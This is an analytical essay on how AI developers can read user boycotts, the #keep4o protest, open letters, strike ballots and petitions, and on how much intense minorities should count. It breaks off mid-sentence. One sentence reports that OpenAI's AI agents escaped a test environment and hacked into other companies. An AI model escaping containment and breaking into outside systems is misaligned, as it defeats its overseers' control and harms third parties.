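The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked random samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who had used Claude was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. The rise of 1.4 percentage points between the first two surveys represents about 3.7 million people. But each survey found only about 50 to 90 Claude users, and Epoch AI's published margins of error imply that the true rise could have been from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The upward trend over the three surveys was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test), and it wouldn't have been significant if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services.

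The first survey also took place after the surge had begun, so these data don't allow a comparison of Claude's use before and after the deal. People who tried Claude hadn't necessarily left ChatGPT. Alberto reports that one in five chatbot users had more than one of the apps installed.

Some people may have downloaded Claude that weekend to punish OpenAI, and others to reward Anthropic, which would be a buycott. Others had probably just seen the name in the news, since the President had attacked the company and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The Goya study had the same advertising problem, and it may be worse here because far fewer people had tried Claude than had heard of ChatGPT.

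ChatGPT had also been losing ground for a long time. Its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about 2 points a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 38.1% in April, which is a fall of 2.4 points a month. If the earlier decline had simply continued, the share would have been about 39.3%, so the boycott might account for roughly one point. On another measure, ChatGPT's share of daily US users had been falling by 2.5 points a month between August and February, which would leave nothing for the boycott to explain. (This assumes that the decline would have continued in a straight line, which nobody can check.)

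The earlier losses had ordinary commercial causes. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Google's Gemini had grown from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in a quarter, helped by a new model. Claude's US share rose 11.6 points, from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell 7.2 points. Gemini's share held steady, so the other 4.4 points came from smaller rivals.

ChatGPT continued to grow for the rest of 2026. In June it became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower data reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The same month, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that it had lost its majority of the market. A product can gain users while losing market share when the whole market is growing. By autumn ChatGPT had a billion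 weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT sessions at a record 61.35 billion in September. ChatGPT's share looks much higher when measured by sessions because someone who opens it 20 times a day is counted 20 times.

OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the deal made some users angry enough to leave and that nearly everyone else stayed. It couldn't conclude that those who stayed approved, because a person can dislike a military contract and still want help with her homework. It also couldn't tell what would bring back those who left, because the cancellations didn't show which of the organisers' demands each subscriber shared. The organisers wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to technology industry political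 funds, and they wanted the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Futurism. He may have been responding to lost customers, but the press coverage and criticism from employees would have been reason enough. As with Goya, the campaign may have had more effect through bad publicity than through lost sales.

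### The users who wanted an old model back

People who dislike OpenAI can switch to a similar chatbot, but users who want a particular OpenAI model can't get it elsewhere. In August 2025, many of those users protested to the company instead of leaving.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option, mostly for paying users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

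Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August, an average of 3.9 posts per account. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of 9.9 per account. It runs from August to March and excludes replies and reposts.

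The 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, so the number of posts overstates the number of people posting about tenfold. Those accounts equal about one for every 144,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. The number of posts was also a poor guide to how many people still used the model. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, when OpenAI said that the vast majority of usage had already moved to newer models.

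Wu sorted the posts by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o and by what they asked for. A post could fall into more than one category.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 37% | Accountability from the company | 46% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
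| Users' rights | 29% | Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | More choice for users | 20% |
| Wider public and ethical concerns | 25% | Stop stigmatising its users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | A fair transition, including notice | 12% |

Fewer than half of the roughly 28,000 posts that made a demand asked for GPT-4o itself. Demands for "accountability" were for OpenAI to explain major changes, respond to concerns and take responsibility for the effects. Only about 1% of the posts with a demand asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

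The percentages are rough. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far published checks only for the reasons, based on 200 posts. In those checks, a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority of five AI models on most categories. The percentages also count posts rather than people, so one person who wrote 200 posts about companionship would count as much as 200 people who each wrote one about notice. Accounts averaged ten posts each, but a few could have written hundreds.

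In Lai's study, two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, 13% described practical dependence, such as a business process built around the model, and 6% did both. The share expressing attachment was lower in Wu's study, at 15% of all posts clear enough to classify, or 37% of those that gave a reason. The protest may have become less about attachment after August, or the two studies may have defined attachment differently.

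Lai also argues that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights. Posts about losing a choice used rights language more often, but Lai's method can show only a correlation. Part of that correlation may exist because talk of choice itself counted as a form of rights language.

### Was it really one user in a thousand?

OpenAI's 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and after August they mostly couldn't select the model, so their not using it doesn't show that they preferred another.

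The announcement doesn't specify whether "users" means people who use ChatGPT weekly or on a given day. If it means the 900 million weekly users, then 0.1% is 900,000 people. Dividing by Alberto's figures for subscribers gives

900,000 / 35 million ≈ 2.6%

for individual subscribers, or 1.8% of all 50 million. If it means daily users, and half of weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, the number of people choosing GPT-4o is 450,000 and the two shares are 1.3% and 0.9%. So somewhere between one and three in every hundred paying users were probably choosing GPT-4o each day, which is about 10 to 25 times the share that OpenAI gave.

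Even this may be too low, because someone who used GPT-4o only at weekends would be missing from the count on most days. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had selected, which may have led some people to give up on GPT-4o. A few people, though, probably kept it selected out of habit. Even with these corrections, GPT-4o's users were probably a minority of subscribers. OpenAI was right that most people had moved on, but "one in a thousand users" made the group sound much smaller than "one in forty paying customers" would have.

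These figures also give a rough participation rate, which is missing for almost every other AI protest. GPT-4o had between 70 and 140 daily users for each account that posted under the hashtag over eight months. Some of the people who posted had stopped using the model by January, so the true rate could be quite different. But a developer who sees a few thousand accounts protesting the loss of a product could reasonably guess that several hundred thousand people will miss it.

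### What did the protest tell OpenAI that its logs didn't?

Usage logs record only choices among the available options. In the days after 7 August, they would have shown GPT-4o's former users moving smoothly to GPT-5, because most had no other option. OpenAI learned from the complaints that some users wanted to go back. It said paying users had told it that they needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

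Logs can show that someone spent two hours a day with GPT-4o, but not whether they were writing a novel, running a business or talking to what felt like a friend. The difference matters when choosing a replacement, because a more capable model might satisfy the novelist, but its capability may not matter to someone who misses a friend. OpenAI said the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

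Protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. One creative professional quoted by Lai called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it gave 15 days' warning. Giving notice was easier than keeping the model for good, and OpenAI could have done it even if it thought that retiring GPT-4o was right.

The emotional attachment is harder to interpret. Many protesters saw it as a reason to keep GPT-4o. But Wu notes that OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, so the company could have taken the same posts as a reason to retire the old model. The strength of the protesters' feelings doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them or whether a small attached group should get its way. To find out whether GPT-4o was helping or harming these users, OpenAI would have needed to follow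 how they were doing over time, including the many who never posted.

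## What do open letters, petitions and strikes over AI show?

To interpret a letter or petition about AI, a developer needs to know how many people had the chance to take part and what they had to do or give up to do so. OpenAI could compare the #keep4o posts with its own records of who used GPT-4o. Someone reading an open letter usually sees only the signers' names and can't tell how many people saw the text and decided not to sign, while a union holding a strike ballot knows exactly how many members could have voted. Most letters and petitions about AI fall somewhere between these extremes.

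### Why did people sign the pause letter?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Taken at face value, this means that the signatories wanted the pause.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the earliest signers of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and some doubted that it was the right step. A large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite having "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read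 all of it.

Most of them wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, and one thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, as well as extinction.

The signers also disagreed about what AI companies should do. James Koppel thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, but wanted regulators to be able to inspect its training data and methods.

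All the signers who replied thought AI development was moving too fast. The letter was therefore decent evidence that its signers wanted more caution, but poor evidence that they wanted this particular pause. The study is small, and about three-quarters of those emailed didn't reply. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to reply and explain themselves.

### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence?

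The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is much shorter, so it contains less to disagree with. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably. Still, as with the marchers in London, convincing evidence of safety might satisfy some signers but not those who object to the companies' power.

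More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the evening of 22 October. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, or about one person in 60,000 worldwide. Most of the later signers may have held the same view in October but not yet heard of the statement, so the ninefold rise doesn't mean that opposition to superintelligence grew ninefold.

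According to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the signers include five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists. Their opinion on whether anyone could control a superintelligence is worth having. But winning a Nobel prize doesn't help someone know what the public wants, and scientists of that standing are hardly typical members of the public.

Even as a guide to expert opinion, a list of famous signers is incomplete, because it doesn't show how many experts were asked to sign. Before publishing the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute personally approached researchers and people in the industry, and hundreds of them signed. Suppose 300 experts sign a letter. If 400 were approached, most of those approached probably agree with it, but if 5,000 were approached, those who agree might be a small minority.

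Endorsements by organisations are even harder to count. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is backed by religious and campaign groups, the American Federation of Teachers, and SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers. Counting all of the roughly 160,000 people SAG-AFTRA represents as signers would add more people than have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but the union's leaders may have endorsed the declaration without asking most of them.

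### What share of AI companies' employees signed?

Letters by a company's staff are easier to interpret because outsiders have at least a rough idea of how many people work there.

The clearest case by this standard is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, 738 of the company's roughly 770 employees (about 96%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him.

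But employees had other reasons to sign. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so they could have carried out the threat without becoming unemployed. A planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing was awkward. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

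Let p be the share of employees who sincerely wanted Altman back, and s the share of the others who signed anyway, because of money or pressure. If everyone who wanted him back signed, then

share who signed = p + s(1 − p)

Since 96% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, 96% wanted Altman back if everyone who wanted him back signed and nobody else did. If 80% of the others signed anyway, the share who wanted him back was about 79%, and if 90% did, it was only 58%. So a majority probably wanted him back, but the letter doesn't prove that the staff were nearly unanimous. The letter was also about who should run OpenAI, so it is little evidence of what they wanted the company to do with AI.

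Two letters in 2026 were about AI itself. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic was then refusing to give up the same limits in its negotiations with the Pentagon. In July, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down automated AI research.

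| Letter | Company | Signers | Approximate staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstating Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI | 738 | 770 | 96% |
| Military limits, February 2026 | Google | almost 400 | 200,000 | 0.2% |
| Military limits, February 2026 | OpenAI | more than 50 | under 10,000 | at least 0.5% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, first day | Google | 191 | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, first day | OpenAI | 330 | under 10,000 | at least 3% |

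The staff totals for 2026 come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and Google's total is for its parent company, Alphabet. The signer counts for the military letter come from Engadget, which counted just over 450 in all. The July figures come from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list of signers. Another 533 signers worked at Anthropic, which would be about 11% of its staff if it had 5,000 employees (a guess).

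Google's share is low partly because the company is so large. Most of Alphabet's employees don't build AI models, and many may never have seen either letter. If 10,000 of them worked on AI and all 191 signers were in that group, the share would be nearly 2%, about 20 times as high. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the people who build its models were unusually reluctant to sign.

### Did signing put anyone's career at risk?

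Whether an employee can safely sign an open letter can depend on the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of AI risks as severe as human extinction. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names. OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to the work the letter proposed. Ordinary employees of either company therefore had little reason to fear signing, and some may have thought it would make them look good.

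The share of signers who stay anonymous gives a rough idea of how risky people think signing is. About half of the military letter's early signers were anonymous, compared with 267 of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, or 24%. Signers may have felt that opposing their employer over a lucrative contract was more dangerous than agreeing with its leaders, though the two letters also drew on a different mix of companies.

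A named signature is better evidence of strong feeling than an anonymous one, but allowing anonymity encourages cautious employees to sign, so the total should be closer to the number who agree. The organisers of both 2026 letters checked that even anonymous signers worked at the companies. According to Wu, signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had to use a company email address or provide other proof of employment.

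Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lost at least one employee over its Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal AI without human authorisation. One resignation is almost no evidence of what the other staff thought. But it leaves little doubt that one senior person minded enough to give up her job, which a developer can't learn from a signature.

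Money could bias employees' letters in either direction. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so asking for slower development could cost them money, which makes the request more believable. But if every company slows down together, the leading companies may keep their lead, so slowing down might cost their shareholders little. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were also asking for the ability to slow down later, which cost them nothing immediately.

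### Do employees sign in order to inform one another?

Some letters are meant at least partly for people who might sign them. The February letter accused the government of playing the AI companies off against each other by making each fear that its rivals would back down. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers argued that this would work only while employees didn't know one another's positions, and they wanted the letter to make those positions known.

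The number of signers rose from just over 200 on 26 February to nearly 900 by 10 March. Some of the later signers may have heard about the letter late, and others may have agreed from the start but waited until more people had signed. In Lohmann's account of Leipzig, people learned from an unexpectedly large crowd that many others shared their discontent. A list of colleagues' names could have the same effect. If so, the list grew because people became less afraid to speak rather than because they changed their minds.

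Employees may also want their own company to slow down only if its rivals do. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an Anthropic engineer, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that nobody could slow down unless everyone did. Such preferences are easy to misread, because an engineer could consistently vote against her company slowing down alone and for all of them slowing down together.

The list of signers includes 70 comments, which show how much people who sign the same carefully worded text can disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers don't call for a pause. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought that trying to slow AI down could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous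 yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could foresee unless a slowdown was negotiated soon. Only 6% of the signers left a comment, so we don't know which of these views was most common among them all.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number of signatures passed 1,200 within a day, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 a few days later. A developer could safely conclude that the employees who signed wanted the option of slowing down. But the developer would have to ask them to learn how many would use that option now, because more signatures wouldn't show this.

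The signers know things that outsiders don't. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models were doing more of this work every month and that his team's progress had sped up significantly. But many signers were reacting to the same events, so the 1,134 signatures shouldn't be counted as independent warnings. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, gave this incident as a reason for signing.

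### Why is a strike ballot better evidence than a petition?

In a strike ballot, people who disagree can vote No. A union has a list of everyone entitled to vote, and many unions publish the turnout. Some have outsiders check the result. For example, an independent election service certified SAG-AFTRA's 2024 vote on television animation contracts.

In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers' figures come from *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023) and *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023), both published by their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA). The actors' figures come from announcements by their union, SAG-AFTRA, of its strike ballot and its vote on the final contract. The table also includes SAG-AFTRA's ballot on striking against video game companies.

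| Vote | Yes, among votes cast | Turnout | Yes, among all eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers: authorise a strike, April 2023 | 97.9% | 78.8% | 77% |
| Writers: accept the contract, October 2023 | 98.9% | about 73% | about 72% |
| Actors: authorise a strike, June 2023 | 97.9% | 47.7% | 47% |
| Actors: accept the contract, December 2023 | 78.3% | 38.2% | 30% |
| Video game performers: authorise a strike, September 2023 | 98.3% | 27.5% | 27% |

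(The turnout for the writers' second vote assumes that as many members were eligible as in April.)

The writers and the actors authorised their strikes by almost the same margin, but the writers' vote was much better evidence of what members wanted. Even if every writer who didn't vote was against authorising a strike, 77% of members were in favour. If all the non-voters were in favour, the figure was 98%. For the actors, the range is 47% to 99%, so the ballot alone doesn't prove that a majority of members supported authorising a strike. A majority probably did, because almost all the non-voters would have had to be opposed for most members to be against it.

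A Yes vote also just lets the union's leaders call a strike if negotiations fail. Even a writer who dreads a strike has reason to vote Yes, because a big majority may frighten the studios into a better offer. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Overwhelmingly Approve Strike Authorization Vote by 97.9%* reports that 90% of voting writers authorised a strike in 2007 and 96% did in the last vote before 2023. The 2007 vote led to a strike, but the later one, in 2017, led to a deal without one. A high Yes share is therefore normal, and the record turnout in 2023 was better evidence that writers were unusually determined.

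A writer who would otherwise have worked all year lost about 40% of that year's pay to the strike. But members didn't each choose to give up income, since those who voted No lost it too. Losses also varied enormously, and an actor with no work lined up may have lost almost nothing. The length of a strike is therefore evidence of a union's collective determination, but not of how much each member cared.

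### How much of the 2023 strikes was about AI?

Neither union that went on strike in 2023 held a separate vote on AI, though people often remember the strikes as a revolt against it. The list of demands that WGA (2023) published the day before its strike began has about 15 unresolved items. They cover pay, the number of writers on a show, how long their jobs last, what they earn when people stream their work and, last, AI. The writers wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, from giving writers AI material to adapt and from training AI on their scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

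The writers' union valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. A writer with no opinion on AI could have voted to strike over that gap, and a writer willing to accept less money in return for protection from AI could have cast the same vote.

The actors' demands were even more varied. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) starts with an 11% pay rise and includes a share of streaming revenue, higher pension contributions and hairdressers who can style all types of hair. On AI, the union wanted studios to get performers' informed consent and pay them fairly before making digital copies of them or substantially altering their performances, so it wasn't opposing digital copies as such. A company that sells voice-cloning software could learn more from the conditions performers wanted than from the Yes vote.

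The vote to accept the contract also combined AI with other issues. The contract included SAG-AFTRA's first protections against AI, along with pay rises and better streaming terms. The 22% who voted No may have thought the AI terms were too weak, or the pay too low. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors' strike* (2023) reports that 92% accepted the contract in 2014, 76% in 2017 and 74% in 2020. The 78% support in 2023 was therefore about normal for recent contracts and gives no sign of an unusual revolt over AI.

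SAG-AFTRA's strike against video game companies, which began in July 2024 and lasted almost a year, is better evidence about AI. The companies' spokesperson said at the start that the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals. The main remaining dispute was over protection from AI, so the union was willing to keep its members out of work largely for that. But members had voted on the strike ten months before it began, when pay and safety were also in dispute, and only 27% of those eligible voted for it. About 95% of those voting accepted the final deal in July 2025.

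A union could show how much its members care about AI by asking them to choose between, for example, a 5% pay rise with strict limits on AI and an 8% rise with weaker limits. The share choosing the first would show how many would give up three percentage points of a pay rise for stronger protection. A developer could ask the performers it affects the same question.

### What is a comment worth when software can write it?

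Petitions take little effort to sign, so their size may depend mostly on how many people hear of them. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* and Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late* both call for binding US laws on AI safety. Care2's petition had 29,455 signatures and Resistbot's had 1,394, even though people can sign Resistbot's by text message. Some people may have avoided Resistbot's because its demands are more specific, including a ban on AI systems improving themselves without approval. But that seems unlikely to explain a 21-fold difference, and Care2 probably reached more people.

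The same could happen on a larger scale with Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown promoted by online video creators who claim over 300 million subscribers between them. The petition would have 300,000 names if one in 1,000 subscribers signed and 3 million if one in 100 did, but even then nobody would know what the other 99% thought.

In the simple model of turnout, an action that takes no effort attracts everyone who hears about it and agrees, however little they care. A petition that takes no effort to sign could therefore measure quite well how widely a view is shared among people who had all seen the petition, as long as each person could sign only once. But making a petition easier to sign also makes it easier to add signatures from invented people.

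In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million to produce 8.5 million of them, many using the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million, supporting net neutrality, under invented names.

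Fake comments make the total number of comments less informative, just as unpredictable activists do in Ekmekci and Lauermann's model. If an agency would get 2,000 more genuine objections to a harmful policy than to a harmless one, but the number of fake comments typically varies by 100,000, the agency could learn almost nothing about the policy from the total, even though thousands of people had written sincerely.

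Language models make mass campaigns harder to detect because they can word every comment differently, whereas officials used to be able to spot many campaigns by their repeated text. In 2025 Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 emails, mostly opposing a plan to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Campaigners had sent them through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help generate messages. When the agency's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written. The agency's board narrowly rejected the plan. The denials mean the agency couldn't assume that every email came from the person named on it, though they don't show that most of the emails were fake.

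### Can identity checks and personal reasons help?

Checking identities can restore some of a count's value. The Future of Life Institute makes people who sign its open letters confirm an email address, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. That stops careless fraud, though a determined person can create many addresses. A company email address is much harder to fake, so we can be more confident about a thousand verified AI employees than about a million anonymous comments. (Bots can also fill in online surveys, so pollsters need checks too.)

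A developer can estimate how many emails are genuine by checking a random sample of senders. If it receives 20,000 emails, contacts 100 of the senders at random and finds that 60 really wrote, then about 12,000 of the emails are genuine, give or take 2,000. If some senders don't reply, it can count only those who confirm and treat the result as a minimum.

Strict checks also deter people who fear retaliation or don't want to hand over their personal details, and those may be the people with the most to complain about. Even perfect checks only establish who signed. A developer can't infer what everyone else wants from a million genuine signatures, as the calculation of the petition's effective sample size showed.

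The personal reasons people give in comments can be useful even if the number of comments isn't. A company might get 5,000 emails objecting to its AI hiring tool, including one from an applicant who says the tool rejected her CV until she removed a two-year career break. The company can run the same CV through the tool with and without the break. If the scores differ, it has found a fault, even if the other 4,999 emails came from fake senders.

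It also doesn't matter much whether the applicant used a chatbot to write the email. Many people can describe a problem but struggle to write a persuasive letter, and ignoring anything that sounds like AI would shut some of them out. But a chatbot can also invent a moving story about a career break, so a developer should give the most weight to details it can check.

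## Should a few who care a lot outweigh many who care a little?

A developer that knew exactly what everyone wants, and how much, still might not know what to do. In the imaginary world A, 60% of people would give up an hour on average to stop a new AI system. Suppose the other 40% would each give up three hours to have it. More data won't settle which group should get its way, because people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about how much each person's wishes should count.

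The political scientist Robert Dahl raised the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another, and thought that probably nobody would want the majority to win every time. Hill (2022) notes in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that Dahl blamed intense preferences about the western lands for the American Civil War. But Dahl found no constitutional rule that would solve the problem. The candidates he rejected included judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate, according to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Dahl preface to democratic theory*. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly.

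Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate the question with a dinner party where two couples are deciding how to spend the rest of the evening. Three of the four don't much mind, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Some theorists would say letting him have his way is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

Kendall and Carey denied that a preference should win just because it is intense. They took intensity seriously because they believed that a majority needs the minority's cooperation, and that a system that ignores strong feelings will be unstable and get less done. In their view, the most a political system can do is help each side correctly predict how the other will react. They doubted that voters could make such predictions in an election, or that polls asking people how strongly they agree would be much use.

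Kendall and Carey's argument is a good reason to listen to minorities who can withdraw their cooperation. An AI company, for example, would be unwise to ignore its best engineers. But an illustrator whose drawings went into a training set has no cooperation to withdraw, so if she deserves a hearing, it must be mostly for some other reason.

### How much more would the minority have to care?

The simplest way to take intensity into account is to add it up. If a share s of the population wants one outcome and everyone else wants the opposite, the minority has the larger total when

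minority's average intensity / majority's average intensity > (1 − s) / s

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It rises quickly as the minority gets smaller, but falls if most other people are indifferent, because only those who object count against the minority.

| Share in the minority | Break-even ratio if everyone else objects | Break-even ratio if 90% of the others are indifferent |
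|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 |

In world A, the 40% who want the system would care three times as much as its opponents, twice the break-even ratio. In the second row, where most of the others are indifferent, the 10% outnumber the 9% who object, so they would win even if they cared slightly less than the objectors.

The users who wanted GPT-4o back were a minority who cared a lot, and most other users probably didn't mind whether they got it. A developer deciding whether to keep an old model should therefore find out how many people would object to keeping it, instead of assuming that everyone who doesn't use it objects.

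However, people can seem indifferent when each has only a little to lose. Suppose keeping an old feature would cost each of a million subscribers five cents a month. Nobody would protest over five cents, but the total is $50,000. If only 1,000 subscribers want the feature, it has to be worth more than $50 a month to each of them to outweigh that cost, which is again about 1,000 times what each subscriber would pay.

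### Why do politicians side with intense minorities?

In *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill (2022) argues that politicians who want only to win votes will sometimes side with an intense minority, even if they know the majority disagrees.

The formal version of the theory has three voters. Two want one policy and the third wants the opposite. Voters also choose candidates for other reasons, so a candidate's policy only changes the chance of winning each vote, and it changes that chance more for voters who care more. With one set of Hill's numbers, the third voter has an intensity of 6 and the other two have an intensity of 1. A candidate who backs the third voter, against a rival who backs the majority, has an 80% chance of getting that voter's support and a 45% chance of getting each of the others'. That gives an expected total of

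0.80 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.70 votes

and leaves the rival with 1.30. Both candidates do better by backing the minority whenever its intensity is greater than the majority's combined intensity. So in this model, competition for votes leads politicians to follow the break-even rule, though none of them cares about fairness.

Candidates can't see intensity directly, so voters who care a lot prove it with costly political action, and this uses up some of the benefit. Let q be the chance that any voter is intense, and suppose it is below a half. Call an intense voter's intensity B. The minority gets its way only when its voter is intense and the other two are not, which has a probability of q(1 − q)². The minority voter then gains B and the others lose 1 each, so the net gain is B − 2. But every intense voter, on either side, has to spend at least (1 − q)² on proving it. Political action therefore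 makes the three voters better off overall only if

q(1 − q)² × (B − 2) > 3q × (1 − q)²

which simplifies to B > 5. If the candidates could simply read voters' minds, siding with the minority would be worthwhile for any B above 2. When B is between 2 and 5, the effort of proving intensity costs more than the better decisions are worth. A developer that makes people march before it believes them is imposing a similar cost.

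Hill's chapter *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* offers two case histories as evidence. In the early 2000s, most Americans supported federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but federal policy stayed strict for most of the decade. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities supported new gun regulations, but Congress passed none. Hill finds that in both cases an intense minority seems to have shown how strongly it objected by taking action that required time, effort or money.

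Both cases fit the theory, but they fit other explanations too. In their review of the book *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) object that politicians often don't know what their constituents want. Politicians surveyed by Broockman and Skovron greatly underestimated support for background checks, so some opponents of new gun laws may have thought they were siding with the majority. The reviewers add that American institutions frustrate majorities anyway. Hill replies that candidates would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew everyone's position and intensity. That is true of the model, but it doesn't show that this happened with guns.

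Even if Hill is right, the theory explains how to win votes, not whose wishes should prevail. A company that wants to keep its subscribers has a similar incentive to please those closest to leaving, but not those who will stay whatever happens or those who never subscribed.

### What if extra votes cost more and more?

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care without marching. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across a set of issues, and buying v votes on one issue costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, an explanation by advocates of the method, describes this as giving everyone a fixed amount of voice, so that using more of it on one issue leaves less for the others.

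Suppose 60 people mildly want a company to remove a chatbot's voice feature, and 40 people badly want to keep it. The 60 cast one vote each, using 60 credits in total. The 40 cast two votes each, using 160 credits in total. The feature stays by 80 votes to 60, although it would have lost an ordinary vote by 60 to 40.

The price is quadratic so that people will buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If a vote on some issue is worth u credits to someone, v votes give her a net benefit of

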